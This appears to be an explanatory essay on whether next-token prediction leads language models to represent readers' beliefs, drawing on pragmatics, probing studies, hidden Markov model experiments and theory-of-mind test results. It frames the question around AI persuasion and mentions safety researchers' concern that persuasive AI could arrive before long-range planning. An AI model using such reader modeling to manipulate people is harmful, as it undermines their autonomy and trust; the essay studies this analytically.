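# Next-token prediction and the modeling of readers' beliefs and reactions

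## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A language model is a computer program that predicts text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on one. Developers give it an enormous amount of human writing and adjust it until it predicts that writing well. Much of that writing was meant for particular readers, with words chosen to inform them, win an argument or get a refund. Some people conclude that predicting human text well requires a model of what writers expect their readers to think and feel, and that language models should therefore be persuasive, even where they cannot foresee the effects of their own actions in a room or a computer system. This conclusion bears on which capabilities AI systems acquire first. It combines several claims, and some of them could be true while others are false.

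*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reprints a charity appeal from the Save the Children website about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl who faces hunger. The writer says she is "from Mali, Africa" because some readers may be unsure where Mali is. The appeal opens with a promise that any money the reader donates will go to Rokia, which answers a common doubt about where donations end up. Later, the writer addresses readers who suspect that a few dollars change nothing by saying that her life will change for the better "as a result of your financial gift". "Desperately poor" appeals to the reader's feelings, and "other caring sponsors" implies that people who give are caring. Other words hardly depend on the reader. The writer would need the "a" before "7-year-old girl" for any audience in English, and Rokia's age would be the same.

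Replies to anticipated objections can take up most of a text. One example is a draft of a Wikipedia fundraising banner in *desktop-en-03*, a ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, the task tracker of Wikipedia's parent organization. The banner asks people not to scroll past a "1-minute read", which implies that it won't take long. It asks them to think how often they visited Wikipedia in the past year, which implies that the number is higher than they'd have guessed. To show that €5 is worth giving, it says that €5 from everyone reading at that moment would meet the goal in a couple of hours. It then concedes that Wikipedia "is not perfect". There would be little reason to include any of these sentences if the banner weren't meant for a skeptical, hurried reader.

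The *imagined reader* is the person a writer has in mind while writing. The *actual reader* is whoever reads the text, and may be quite different. A *reader model* is any information inside a language model about what a reader knows, believes, feels or will accept, if that information affects the text the model produces. This loose definition doesn't require a complete picture of anyone's mind. Some researchers use the term more strictly. In *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025), a study of detective fiction, a reader model is a mathematical function that takes a story and a paragraph number and returns the probability that a reader who has got that far assigns to each suspect being the culprit. A novelist who wants the butler to look guilty until the last chapter needs some sense of these probabilities.

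### Next-token prediction

Language models handle text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a text, a model produces a probability for every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), uses the example "So long and thanks for". In a toy version with only four possible next words, the model gives 44 percent to "all", 33 percent to "the", 15 percent to "your" and 8 percent to "that". To generate text, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation.

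*Next-token prediction* is the training method. The program goes through a real document position by position. At each position, it computes probabilities for the next token from the true preceding text, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that really came next. Nobody has to label the document, and nobody notes whom it was for or how its readers took it.

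The measure of success is *prediction loss*, the average surprise per token. The surprise at a single token is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and the unit is the bit. A token that got probability 1/2 costs one bit, and a token that got 1/32 costs five. For a text of T tokens:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(token | preceding tokens)

The sum runs over all T tokens, and training pushes the result down. Many papers use natural logarithms and report the loss in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a study of machine-written stories that uses nats, one model's entire story was the word "Silence". A second language model, scoring the story with no text before it, gave it a loss of 6.2 nats per token, or almost 9 bits. A token has that loss when the model gives it a probability of about 1 in 490. Loss is generally high at the start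 of a text because nothing yet indicates what the text is about.

In the Rokia appeal, the token after "from Mali," is "Africa". To use invented numbers, one version of a model might carry information that the text addresses distant donors and give "Africa" a probability of 1/4, while another version lacks that information and gives it 1/32. The loss on that token is two bits for the first version and five for the second. In a letter of a hundred tokens, this difference changes the average loss by 0.03 bits per token. The information therefore lowers the loss, but how much it does so over a whole body of text depends on what share of the words are like "Africa" rather than "a".

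A *base model* has had only this training. It will continue a text such as a letter or a recipe, but it has no settled habit of answering questions. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through *post-training*, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into two stages. In instruction tuning, the model learns from requests paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, people usually compare two responses and mark which they would accept, and further training makes the model more likely to produce responses of that kind. A base model's information about readers comes only from its training text, which includes what people wrote for readers and any replies and reviews those readers left. An assistant has also been trained on feedback from people who read and judged candidate answers. If an assistant is persuasive, the cause may therefore be next-token prediction, post-training or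 both.

### Beliefs, rooms and computers

*Theory of mind* is the ability to explain and predict behavior from beliefs, desires and feelings. According to Leslie (1994), Premack and Woodruff coined the term in 1978. The usual illustration is a story that Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith acted out for children with puppets in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (1985). Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The question is where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back.

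Sally will look in the basket. As Leslie (2000) points out, predicting this correctly requires taking account of both her desire for the marble and her false belief about where it is. Someone who tracked only the marble would answer "the box". Children can generally answer correctly by about the age of four.

A friend who wants Sally to find the marble will tell her that Anne moved it, while a prankster will keep quiet. Both use a causal understanding of Sally's mind to choose what to do, not just to predict where she will look. This is called *planning theory of mind*, and it is closer than prediction alone to what a fundraiser does.

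*Environment dynamics* describe how the state of a world changes after an action, written as the probability p(next state | state, action). In the same room, the state is "marble in basket", the action is Anne moving the marble to the box, and the next state is "marble in box" with a probability close to one, or a little lower if the lid sticks. In a computer, the state might be the files and running programs, the action might be deleting a file, and the next state might be a crash. An agent pursuing a goal over many steps has to make such predictions repeatedly, basing each on the one before, and these predictions may not involve Sally's beliefs at all.

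People are part of the world, and talking to them is an action. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) treats utterances as actions by which a speaker gets others to behave in ways that bring about what the speaker wants. A model of dynamics could therefore cover readers too, by giving the probability of a reader's next belief given their present belief and a message. A persuader who plans ahead needs a model like this. The claim about language models only makes sense if "environment dynamics" excludes how readers respond to messages and covers the rest of the world, such as rooms, machines, file systems and markets. The claim is then that a model can learn how people respond to words without learning how other things respond to actions.

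### The five links

Taken apart, the argument has five links.

1. Writers fit their text to the readers they expect.
2. Lower prediction loss rewards a model for recovering information about those readers.
3. Trained models have in fact recovered it.
4. What they have recovered carries over to actual readers.
5. It gives them persuasive skill, without a model of environment dynamics.

Any step in this chain could fail. Writers might adapt every sentence to their audience, but the adaptation might affect so few tokens, or follow such simple habits of phrasing, that representing the audience barely improves a model's predictions. Even if representing the audience would improve predictions, training might not produce that representation, because something cruder gets most of the benefit. And a model might represent readers very well but be persuasive for other reasons, such as having learned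 many facts or never tiring.

The readers a writer imagines may differ from actual readers, as Rokia's appeal illustrates. Small and colleagues gave people at a Pennsylvania university five dollars for filling in a survey, then a letter inviting them to donate some of it. Those who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, while those who read only statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.17. (Both figures leave out participants who had first had a short lesson on the tendency to give more to a named individual.) These results suggest that fundraisers who lead with a single child know how their readers will react, but FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2024 repeat by Maier and colleagues that found no support for the effect. If the repeat is right, a model that had learned perfectly what fundraisers expect of their readers would also have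 learned this mistaken expectation.

The argument's parts come from different sources. Andreas proposed that a model predicting the next word can infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. The essay *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, distinguished the system that predicts text from the characters who appear in its output. This distinction raises the question of whose readers a model would be modeling. By 2021, AI safety researchers were arguing that persuasive AI might come well before AI capable of long-range planning, since a persuasive conversation can take only minutes.

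### "Requires", "rewards" and "has produced"

People who make the argument tend to slide between three verbs, and they are not equally strong.

The claim that good prediction *requires* a reader model means that no system could reach a given loss without one. A single system that reached that loss without a reader model would refute it. The claim must also specify the loss, because a table of which words tend to follow which can predict text crudely without modeling readers. The requirement can therefore only begin at some loss lower than the table's.

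The claim that prediction *rewards* a reader model is much more modest. It means that if two systems are otherwise identical, the one with the information about the reader gets the lower loss, as in the invented example of "Africa". A system without a reader model may still do well, just as students who crammed can pass an exam that rewards understanding. The claim that training *has produced* a reader model is about a particular system. Testing it means examining that system, and the result may not hold for another.

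If the strong statement were true, any model with a low enough loss would contain a reader model, and nobody would need to look inside to check. The weaker statement, that training rewards modeling readers, doesn't imply this. Finding a reader model in one system doesn't prove the strong statement either, because another system might predict text equally well without one.

Andreas makes a guarded claim about what training has produced, which is that current models "sometimes infer approximate, partial representations" of an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. In *Simulators*, janus writes about the limit, arguing that if loss keeps falling, the model "must be learning to interpret and predict all patterns represented in language". That could be true of the limit and still tell us little about a model some distance short of it.

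In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) had a base model continue a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. In the continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference and Linda's chances fade. According to the paper, generating this "requires modeling the beliefs, intentions, and desires of Linda and David", as well as those of the story's implicit author. That may be true, but the claim doesn't cover the story's readers. A model of the implicit author would include them only if that author had them in mind and the text gives some sign of it.

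## How text carries information about readers, and why prediction rewards using it

Next-token prediction gives a model access to readers only through text. Text can still hold a good deal of information about them, because writers adapt their words to the people they expect to read them, readers write down their reactions, and readers influence which texts survive to be collected.

### Writers anticipate their readers

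The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1957 that a speaker who tells people something intends to produce a belief in them and to have them recognize that intention. If that's right, every assertion, even a careless one, involves some guess about its audience. Grice later added that cooperative speakers follow maxims, such as giving as much relevant information as the listener needs and no more.

In 1982 the psychologists Herbert Clark and Gregory Murphy used the term *audience design* for the way speakers fit their words to what particular listeners know. One of Clark's examples, which Bender and Koller (2020) quote in *Climbing towards NLU*, is "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon for the camera." You would only say this to someone who knows the pose with a hand inside the coat, and you would need a longer sentence for anyone else.

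The *rational speech act* model, associated with the cognitive scientists Noah Goodman and Michael Frank, turns this idea into arithmetic. It starts with a listener who takes words literally, then has a speaker choose words by working out what that listener would conclude. Call the fact that the speaker wants to convey w and the words u. In a form close to the one that Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) use in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, the equations are:

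listener: L(w | u) ∝ P(w) if u is true in w, otherwise 0

information: I(u; w) = log₂ L(w | u) − log₂ P(w)

speaker: S(u | w) ∝ exp(α × I(u; w) − c(u))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". P(w) is how likely the listener thought w was before hearing the words, so I(u; w) measures how far the words move the listener toward the truth. The penalty c(u) is higher for longer or more complicated words, and α sets how much the speaker cares about being informative. The model can also include a cleverer listener, who considers why the speaker chose these words and not others. If told that someone ate some of the cookies, this listener concludes that a few are left, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". A language model that inferred a writer's situation from the writer's words would be making a similar inference.

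Suppose a medical writer wants to report a heart attack. If "myocardial infarction" means nothing to a novice, "heart attack" gives the novice one more bit of information. A doctor knows both terms, but also knows that people use "heart attack" loosely to mean cardiac arrest, so the technical term gives the doctor one more bit. If α is 1.79, each extra bit multiplies the odds of a phrase by 6. If the shorter phrase also gets a bonus of 0.41 for brevity, its odds are multiplied by 1.5. For a novice, the odds of "heart attack" are then 6 × 1.5 to 1, or 9 to 1, which is a 90 percent chance. For a doctor they are 1.5 to 6, which is a 20 percent chance. I picked these numbers to come out neatly, but the example shows how the same writer with the same facts can choose different words because of the reader alone.

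The listener in these equations is the imagined reader, who may know more or less than the actual one.

### Reactions and selection

In an email exchange or a forum thread, replies follow the messages they answer, so a model training on the thread has to predict how people respond to what they read. One apology gets "thanks, I appreciate that" and another gets "you call that an apology?", and a model that correctly predicts which apology will get which reply has a lower loss. The replies come from actual readers, but these readers are unrepresentative, because most people who read a post write nothing.

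Product reviews also record people's reactions. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without showing it the star ratings. A single number inside the network tracked whether a review was favorable, and it predicted whether a rating was high or low with 92 percent accuracy. When the experimenters fixed this number at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote favorable or unfavorable reviews. A customer's feelings about a pair of pants affect every later sentence of the review, so inferring them early improves prediction. Most of these customers were reacting to goods rather than writing, but the same reasoning applies to book reviews.

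Fiction includes reactions that few people would post online. A narrator can report that a guest praised the soup but privately hated it, or that a compliment made someone suspicious. Authors imagine these reactions, so a model can learn from them only what authors believe about people.

Selection is a less direct influence. OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2, its 2019 language model, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma, which is roughly Reddit's count of upvotes minus downvotes. Editors and publishers filter text as well, and so does anyone who deletes a post that went badly. The effect on a collection is simple:

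p(text is in the collection) ∝ p(someone writes it) × p(readers keep it)

Suppose writers use two styles of opening paragraph equally often, and 30 percent of texts with the first style pass the filter but only 10 percent of those with the second. The collection then contains three texts with the first style for every one with the second. A model minimizes its loss by giving the first style a probability of 75 percent, so the text it generates will tend to open in the way readers preferred.

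When text is selected for its appeal, the words readers like become more common in the training data. A model can learn these frequencies as it learns that "the" is common, without anything resembling a model of a reader. So a base model might write appealing text partly because of selection, even if it contained no information about anyone's beliefs. GPT-2's filter was also a crude measure of taste, since a link needed only three points to pass and some of the people who upvoted it had probably read only the headline.

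### Text as a mixture

The case for a model inferring anything about writers or readers rests on a fact about probability. A large collection of text comes from many people in many situations. Write s for the situation behind a particular text, including what its writer believes and wants. The text never states s in full, but the best possible prediction of the next token is an average over the possibilities:

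p(next | preceding) = Σ p(s | preceding) × p(next | preceding, s)

The sum runs over every possible situation s. The first factor is how likely s is, given the text so far, and the second is how likely the next token would be if s were the case. As the text goes on, some situations become much more likely than others, and the prediction becomes more precise.

Andreas tested this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, A, which might include "cats are mammals". Another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten propositions its author believes, without identifying the author's type. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small neural network to predict them.

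Suppose that A and B are equally large and don't overlap, and that an article opens with a proposition from A. An author who believes only A would always open this way, while one who believes everything would do so half the time, so the odds are 2 to 1 that the author believes only A. After five propositions from A, the odds are 32 to 1. A predictor that makes this inference assigns a 98.5 percent probability to the next proposition coming from A, and its average surprise about which set comes next is 0.11 bits, compared with one bit for a predictor that ignores the author.

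The network made something very like this inference. Andreas used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activity. Given the network's state at the fifth token, the probe identified the type of author in 98 percent of new articles. If A and B don't overlap, even perfect reasoning would be right only 97.9 percent of the time, because an author who believes everything will occasionally list five propositions from the same set by chance. The information also affected what the network wrote. When Andreas set its starting state to the average for authors who believe only A, it generated text of that type 89 percent of the time.

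Andreas's account covers the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, with no separate variable for the reader. Adding one is an extension of the argument, though a natural one, since a writer's beliefs include beliefs about who will read the text. Let a stand for the author and r for the reader the author has in mind:

p(next | preceding) = Σ p(a, r | preceding) × p(next | preceding, a, r)

The encyclopedia can't show that a network would recover r, because its propositions were listed at random, with no readers in mind. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives some reason to think that a network could store r separately from a. It finds that when several hidden variables generate the training data, *transformers*, the type of neural network behind most current language models, can represent those variables as separate parts. However, the data were artificial, and none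 of the variables was a reader.

A system could get the left side of the equation right without estimating a or r, so the equation doesn't show that good prediction requires a reader model.

### What knowing the reader is worth

Suppose that half the texts in a collection address novices and half address doctors, and that writers choose between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as in the example above. Overall, then, "heart attack" appears 55 percent of the time. A model that can't tell the two groups of texts apart does best by giving it that probability. If we treat each phrase as one token, the model's average surprise is:

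−0.55 × log₂ 0.55 − 0.45 × log₂ 0.45 = 0.993 bits

A model given the type of reader assigns "heart attack" a probability of 90 percent in texts for novices and 20 percent in texts for doctors. Its average surprise is 0.469 bits for novices and 0.722 bits for doctors, or 0.595 bits overall. Knowing the type of reader therefore reduces average surprise by about 0.40 bits each time a writer chooses between these phrases. A model that has to infer the reader from the preceding text could gain at most this much, since it might infer wrongly.

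But suppose texts for doctors are always formal and texts for novices are always chatty. A model could then assign "myocardial infarction" a higher probability in formal text and save the same 0.40 bits. It would have learned that long sentences and Latin words go together, without representing what anybody knows.

The rule helps less when style is an imperfect cue to the reader. If 90 percent of the doctors' texts are formal and so are 10 percent of the novices', the rule lowers the average surprise by 0.24 bits, to 0.75. A model that recognized the reader in every text would lower it by another 0.15. The difference comes from texts such as a doctor's hurried message to a colleague, where the style is chatty but the reader knows the technical term. Prediction rewards information about the reader beyond style in these cases, and the average gain is smaller than the original 0.40 bits.

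*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes the same thing in a simpler setting, where language models predict sequences with a known hidden state. When the latest token almost reveals the hidden state, a table of which token tends to follow which is enough for near-optimal prediction. Similarly, the opening "Dear Patient" almost identifies a letter's reader.

Style is useless in some cases. Suppose an office moves a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday, and Priya announces the change by email. Tom is a recipient in only half of the threads, but in all of them he later writes to Priya, "I've booked the room for the meeting." If he didn't get the announcement, he has booked the wrong day, and Priya corrects him 90 percent of the time. If he did get it, she mentions the new day only 10 percent of the time.

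Everyone writes in the same style throughout, so formality doesn't help predict whether Priya will correct Tom. A model that relies on it has an average loss of one bit on that prediction, compared with 0.47 bits for a model that tracks what Tom believes. The 0.53-bit improvement here depends on the difference between what Tom believes and what Priya knows.

A simple rule could handle this example too, such as "if a name is missing from the list of recipients, expect a correction". The rule fails if Lena tells Tom about the change over lunch, or if Tom is on the list but writes that he hasn't opened his email all week. You can patch the rule for each new case, but eventually the patches become more complicated than keeping track of what Tom has found out, which handles all of these cases. I think this is the best reason to expect that prediction rewards real information about readers' beliefs.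 The size of the reward depends on how often such cases occur in real text and how badly the simple rules do on them, and nobody has measured this for readers in general.

There is some evidence on how much the answers of today's models depend on a prompt's purpose and how much on its wording, although it concerns the person who writes the prompt rather than a reader. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) translated prompts through a chain of languages and back into English, which changes the wording but mostly keeps the meaning. They then measured how much of the variation in a model's answers came from what the user wanted, how much from the phrasing, and how much neither explained.

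Across five models from the Llama and Gemma families, the larger ones usually gave more weight to what the user wanted, but the gains were uneven and often modest. The larger models were also more sensitive to phrasing. Both shares of the variation can grow at once if the unexplained share shrinks. A better model may well get better at using both surface cues and an understanding of people, rather than replacing one with the other.

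### What an ideal model's probabilities contain

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen prove a result about a closely related question, whether someone who knew only the probabilities of texts, and not what the sentences meant, could work out which sentences entail which. A sentence x *entails* a sentence y if y is true whenever x is. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat".

The proof assumes that writers behave like the speaker in the rational speech act model and that their listener absorbs everything the first time. Telling this listener something that follows from what they have already heard gives them zero information. The only thing that then affects whether the writer says it is its cost. After "I have two cats", the sentence "I have a cat" is exactly as pointless as it would be after "I have a cat". This gives a test. The sentence x entails y if and only if:

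p(x, then y) / p(x, then stop) = p(y, then y) / p(y, then stop)

Suppose people who have just written "I have a cat" are a thousand times as likely to stop as to write it again. If they are also a thousand times as likely to stop after "I have two cats" as to add "I have a cat", the two ratios match, and by this test "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". "One is orange" would fail the test as a continuation of "I have two cats", because it gives the listener new information and people add it much more often than they would repeat it.

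This theorem is close to the result required for the argument about readers. It shows that writers' habit of not telling readers what they already know affects the probabilities of texts in a precise way. A model that had learned those probabilities perfectly would contain the information, whether or not anyone could extract it. The paper's more general theorem covers any relation between the meanings of sentences, as long as differences in meaning change the probability of some text. One could apply similar reasoning to readers. If changing the imagined reader changes the probability of at least one text, then an ideal model's probabilities must reflect that change.

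Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that real models are far from ideal. They estimate that a person counting sentences would need about 10¹⁰ to run the test on four-word sentences, roughly the amount of text OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. For ten-word sentences, the figure is about 10¹⁷. A language model can do better than counting because it generalizes, and in a toy language with seven possible utterances, even a very simple model learned enough for the test to work better than chance. But the test depends on the probability that someone will say the same thing twice in a row. Since this is rare in the model's training text, getting that probability wrong hardly affects the loss, so a model can have a low loss and still fail the test.

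Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real models in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* They used models from GPT-2 to Llama 2 and several large sets of sentence pairs that people had labeled for entailment. The test did detect entailment in most of these sets, well above chance, but only after they turned it upside down. Entailed sentences were more probable than the theory allows, not less, and the models with the lowest loss showed the reversed pattern most clearly. (For sentences joined by "and" or "or", the original version did better.)

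To find out why, they looked at runs of six sentences in books, news, Wikipedia and other sources, and counted how often the first five entailed the sixth. By a conservative estimate, a writer who followed the theory would do this in at most about one case in 22,000. Real writers did it more often, from one case in 420 (0.24 percent) on Wikipedia to one in 53 (1.88 percent) in a collection of news articles. In 44 percent of the examples the writer was repeating something, and in 36 percent giving a summary or a conclusion. One angry restaurant customer complains of finding a lemon in a beer and then adds, "Not an orange- a lemon."

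I don't think these results undermine the idea that writers adapt to readers. They contradict the assumption that readers take in everything at once and draw every conclusion for themselves. Writers still have a reader in mind, but a more realistic one. They repeat themselves because readers skim, and they spell out conclusions because readers may not reach them alone.

Merrill and colleagues tried to express this in equations. A version in which listeners sometimes miss a sentence failed to explain the reversal. A version in which an explanation makes the conclusion after it easier to process might succeed, but it doesn't yet predict why some kinds of sentence follow the original rule. They also point out that the reversal could come from errors in the models' probabilities rather than from people's habits. I suspect that repeated vocabulary also contributes, since an entailed sentence usually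 shares words with the one before it.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller object to the whole approach, arguing that language modeling "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", however much text there is. They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and the *communicative intent* behind it, which is what the speaker wants to get across. Communicative intents are about things outside language, such as windows, bank accounts or the speaker's feelings, but the training data contain only the *form* of language, here strings of characters.

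Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one because it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but A accepts its reply, "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't give useful advice. GPT-2 replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller asked it a similar question.

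Andreas grants that a model never sees anyone's mental states during training, but argues that it can still infer them. People on the internet disagree about almost everything, yet a single document usually comes from one person with a fairly consistent set of beliefs and aims. That consistency is visible in the text alone. The encyclopedia shows how this inference can work, since the network recovered the type of author without any labels, and the Amazon reviews show it happening with real text.

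The two sides seem to me to be talking partly about different things. The network that learned the encyclopedia can distinguish people who believe "cats are mammals" from those who don't, but it hasn't learned what a cat is. Bender and Koller would say it hasn't learned the sentence's meaning, and by their definition they'd be right. Andreas needs only the weaker claim that the network contains something that functions as an author's beliefs when it predicts text.

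Even the weaker claim allows a model to learn a lot about readers. Suppose B explains to A what a bowline is the first time the word comes up, and never again. The octopus could learn that B explains new words once, and keep track of which words B has already explained, without knowing that a bowline is a knot. This is information about what a reader knows, and it affects what B writes next. The octopus still couldn't tell A whether the knot will hold. The objection is therefore much stronger against the idea that text alone teaches a model about ropes and bears than against the idea that it teaches a model about readers.

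Bender and Koller argue that a model trained on computer code, without ever seeing the code run, couldn't learn what the code does. But some published code includes unit tests, which list inputs with the outputs they should produce. Bender and Koller accept that these tests could supply some of the missing information if developers gave the model the ability to recognize and interpret them. Forum replies are a bit like unit tests for messages, since they record how somebody reacted to a message. A model in training has to predict the replies anyway, so it may not need anyone to point them out.

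The argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text. Today's assistants give sensible advice about bears and can often work out what a program will print, but many have also learned from images, human feedback or running code, so their success doesn't quite refute the argument.

### Does training produce compact hidden states?

To test whether training produces models that track hidden variables, researchers use *hidden Markov models*, simple machines that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can work out how likely each hidden state is, and this set of probabilities is called a *belief state*. Here "belief" means the observer's estimate of the machine's state, not what a reader believes.

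Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a machine that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random digit. Suppose you start watching at an unknown point and see "01". The random digit must be next, so the chance of a 0 is one half. If you see "10" instead, the chance of a 0 is also one half, but because you don't know where in the cycle you are. The two cases give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the digits after it, because after "01" you know that the random digit will be followed by 0 and then 1.

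Small transformers trained only to predict the next token can keep this kind of distinction, even when it doesn't affect the next token. Shai and colleagues trained one on output from a machine that leads to 36 distinct belief states, many of which imply the same next token. Distances between states inside the network closely matched distances between the true belief states, with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). For distances between next-token predictions, the R² was only 0.31. Information about a reader is often similar, since it may make no difference to the next word but a large difference two paragraphs later.

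This result isn't guaranteed, however, because a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens each time it makes a prediction, so it can recompute what it needs instead of keeping a compact summary. For *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 91 million sequences of turns through Manhattan. On familiar kinds of routes, its top choice for the next turn was legal 100 percent of the time. A model that had learned the real map would also continue two routes in the same way whenever they led to the same intersection and had the same destination, but this one did so in only 65 percent of cases. When the researchers forced it to take random detours, 15 percent of its routes became invalid. A map reconstructed from its behavior contained streets that don't exist.

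A model could likewise write sentences that each suit the reader without keeping a consistent record of what the reader knows by that point. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can give ideal next-token probabilities while its internal state drifts in directions that don't affect them, so a low loss doesn't prove that the internal state is sound.

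Large language models seem able to form belief states without special training. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly invented. Probes recovered the correct belief states from inside the language models with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced these internal states with unrelated ones, the language models' predictions became much worse, which suggests that they were using the original states.

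These figures come from a selected set of sequences that the models already predicted well, so they don't measure how often belief states form. A successful probe also doesn't always mean that the model uses the information. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* reports that a probe could read the belief state in a model's early layers, but changing the activity there did not change the prediction in the expected way.

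None of these sequences looks much like a letter to a donor. The text in Jerpelea's *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) is closer. Jerpelea had a language model write ordinary-looking text while nudging its internal activity in one of eight directions, arranged as if in a ring. The direction stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average, then moved to a neighboring one. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer from scratch on about 100 million tokens of this text, with no labels showing which direction was active where.

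A probe on the new transformer identified the active direction 57.7 percent of the time and recovered the full belief state with an R² of only 0.49. Guessing would identify the direction 12.5 percent of the time, and an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was generated would identify it 76.2 percent of the time. Most of the probe's accuracy came from the transformer learning how each direction affects word choice, since a second transformer, trained on text where the direction jumped at random instead of moving around the ring, reached 52 percent on the same documents.

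Each token carried only about 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence about the hidden variable, yet the transformer still tracked it fairly well. An imagined reader may also have only a small effect on most tokens, as in the Rokia appeal, but that needn't stop a model from picking it up. A reader's beliefs are much harder to follow than eight directions on a ring, though, because there are so many of them and a single sentence can change several at once.

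## Theory-of-mind tests of language models

Psychologists can't observe beliefs directly, so they infer them from what people say and do. Researchers now give language models many of the tests psychologists use. Most are stories like the one about Sally and her marble, which test whether a model can keep track of what a character believes. Persuading someone also requires keeping track of what that person believes and choosing words that suit them. A model could do both badly even if it does well on the stories.

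As with persuasion, post-training may explain an assistant's success, so only a base model's score shows what next-token prediction achieves by itself.

### Is text enough?

For *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote 12 new stories, so that GPT-3 couldn't have seen them in training. In one, Sean puts a book in a box and goes to the kitchen. While he is away, Anna moves the book to a basket. The story ends with "Sean goes to get the book from the", and a model is right if it gives "box" a higher probability than "basket". In a matching version, Sean watches Anna move the book, so the right answer is "basket". Half the versions end with "Sean thinks the book is in the" instead. The team also varied the order in which each story mentions the two places, making 192 passages in all.

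GPT-3 was right on 74.5 percent of the passages. The 613 people in the comparison, who each read one passage, were right 82.7 percent of the time. (The researchers had excluded almost half of their original participants, mostly for failing attention checks. Without those checks, people who named one of the two places were right only 73.1 percent of the time.)

Trott and colleagues concluded that exposure to language can in principle account for some sensitivity to false beliefs. But OpenAI had post-trained this version of GPT-3, text-davinci-002, to follow instructions. The researchers also had the base model, davinci, complete the sentences freely. It was right on 60.4 percent of passages, compared with 73.4 percent for text-davinci-002 on the same measure. The base model did better than a coin flip, but not by much given that the 192 passages are all versions of 12 stories.

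Later base models do better. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the same passages to 41 openly available models, some base and some post-trained. Only 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move, and the average score was 56.4 percent. The best score, again 74.5 percent, came from versions of OLMo 2 13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, and the base version was among the top performers. Scores rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size, while instruction training made no reliable difference. So a base model can match the old post-trained GPT-3 on these stories, though not people.

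The word "thinks" complicates this result. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 models on the 192 passages, after checking that the stories weren't in OLMo 2's training text. The percentages below, derived from their accuracy figures for the base versions of OLMo 2, show how often each model favored the object's original place. A perfect model would score 100 when the character didn't see the object being moved and 0 when the character did.

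| Size of base model | "goes to get", missed the move | "goes to get", saw the move | "thinks", missed the move | "thinks", saw the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25 | 23 | 29 | 25 |
| 7 billion | 4 | 0 | 56 | 31 |
| 13 billion | 54 | 10 | 94 | 81 |
| 32 billion | 83 | 25 | 98 | 65 |

When the story uses "thinks", the 13-billion model answers 94 percent of false-belief questions correctly. But it also gives the original location 81 percent of the time when the character watched the object move, so it is mostly reacting to the word. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that this comes from ordinary usage. A writer who knows that Sean is right will usually say he "knows" where the book is, so "thinks" hints at a mistake. People have the same bias, and Trott and colleagues found that its size in people falls within the range they saw in models. Next-token prediction rewards learning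 this habit, but the habit gives no information about what Sean saw.

The results in the "goes to get" columns are more encouraging. The largest base model favors the original place in 83 percent of stories when the character missed the move and in 25 percent when the character saw it. The two sets of stories differ only in what the character witnessed, so the 58-point gap is good evidence that next-token prediction alone can produce some tracking of characters' beliefs.

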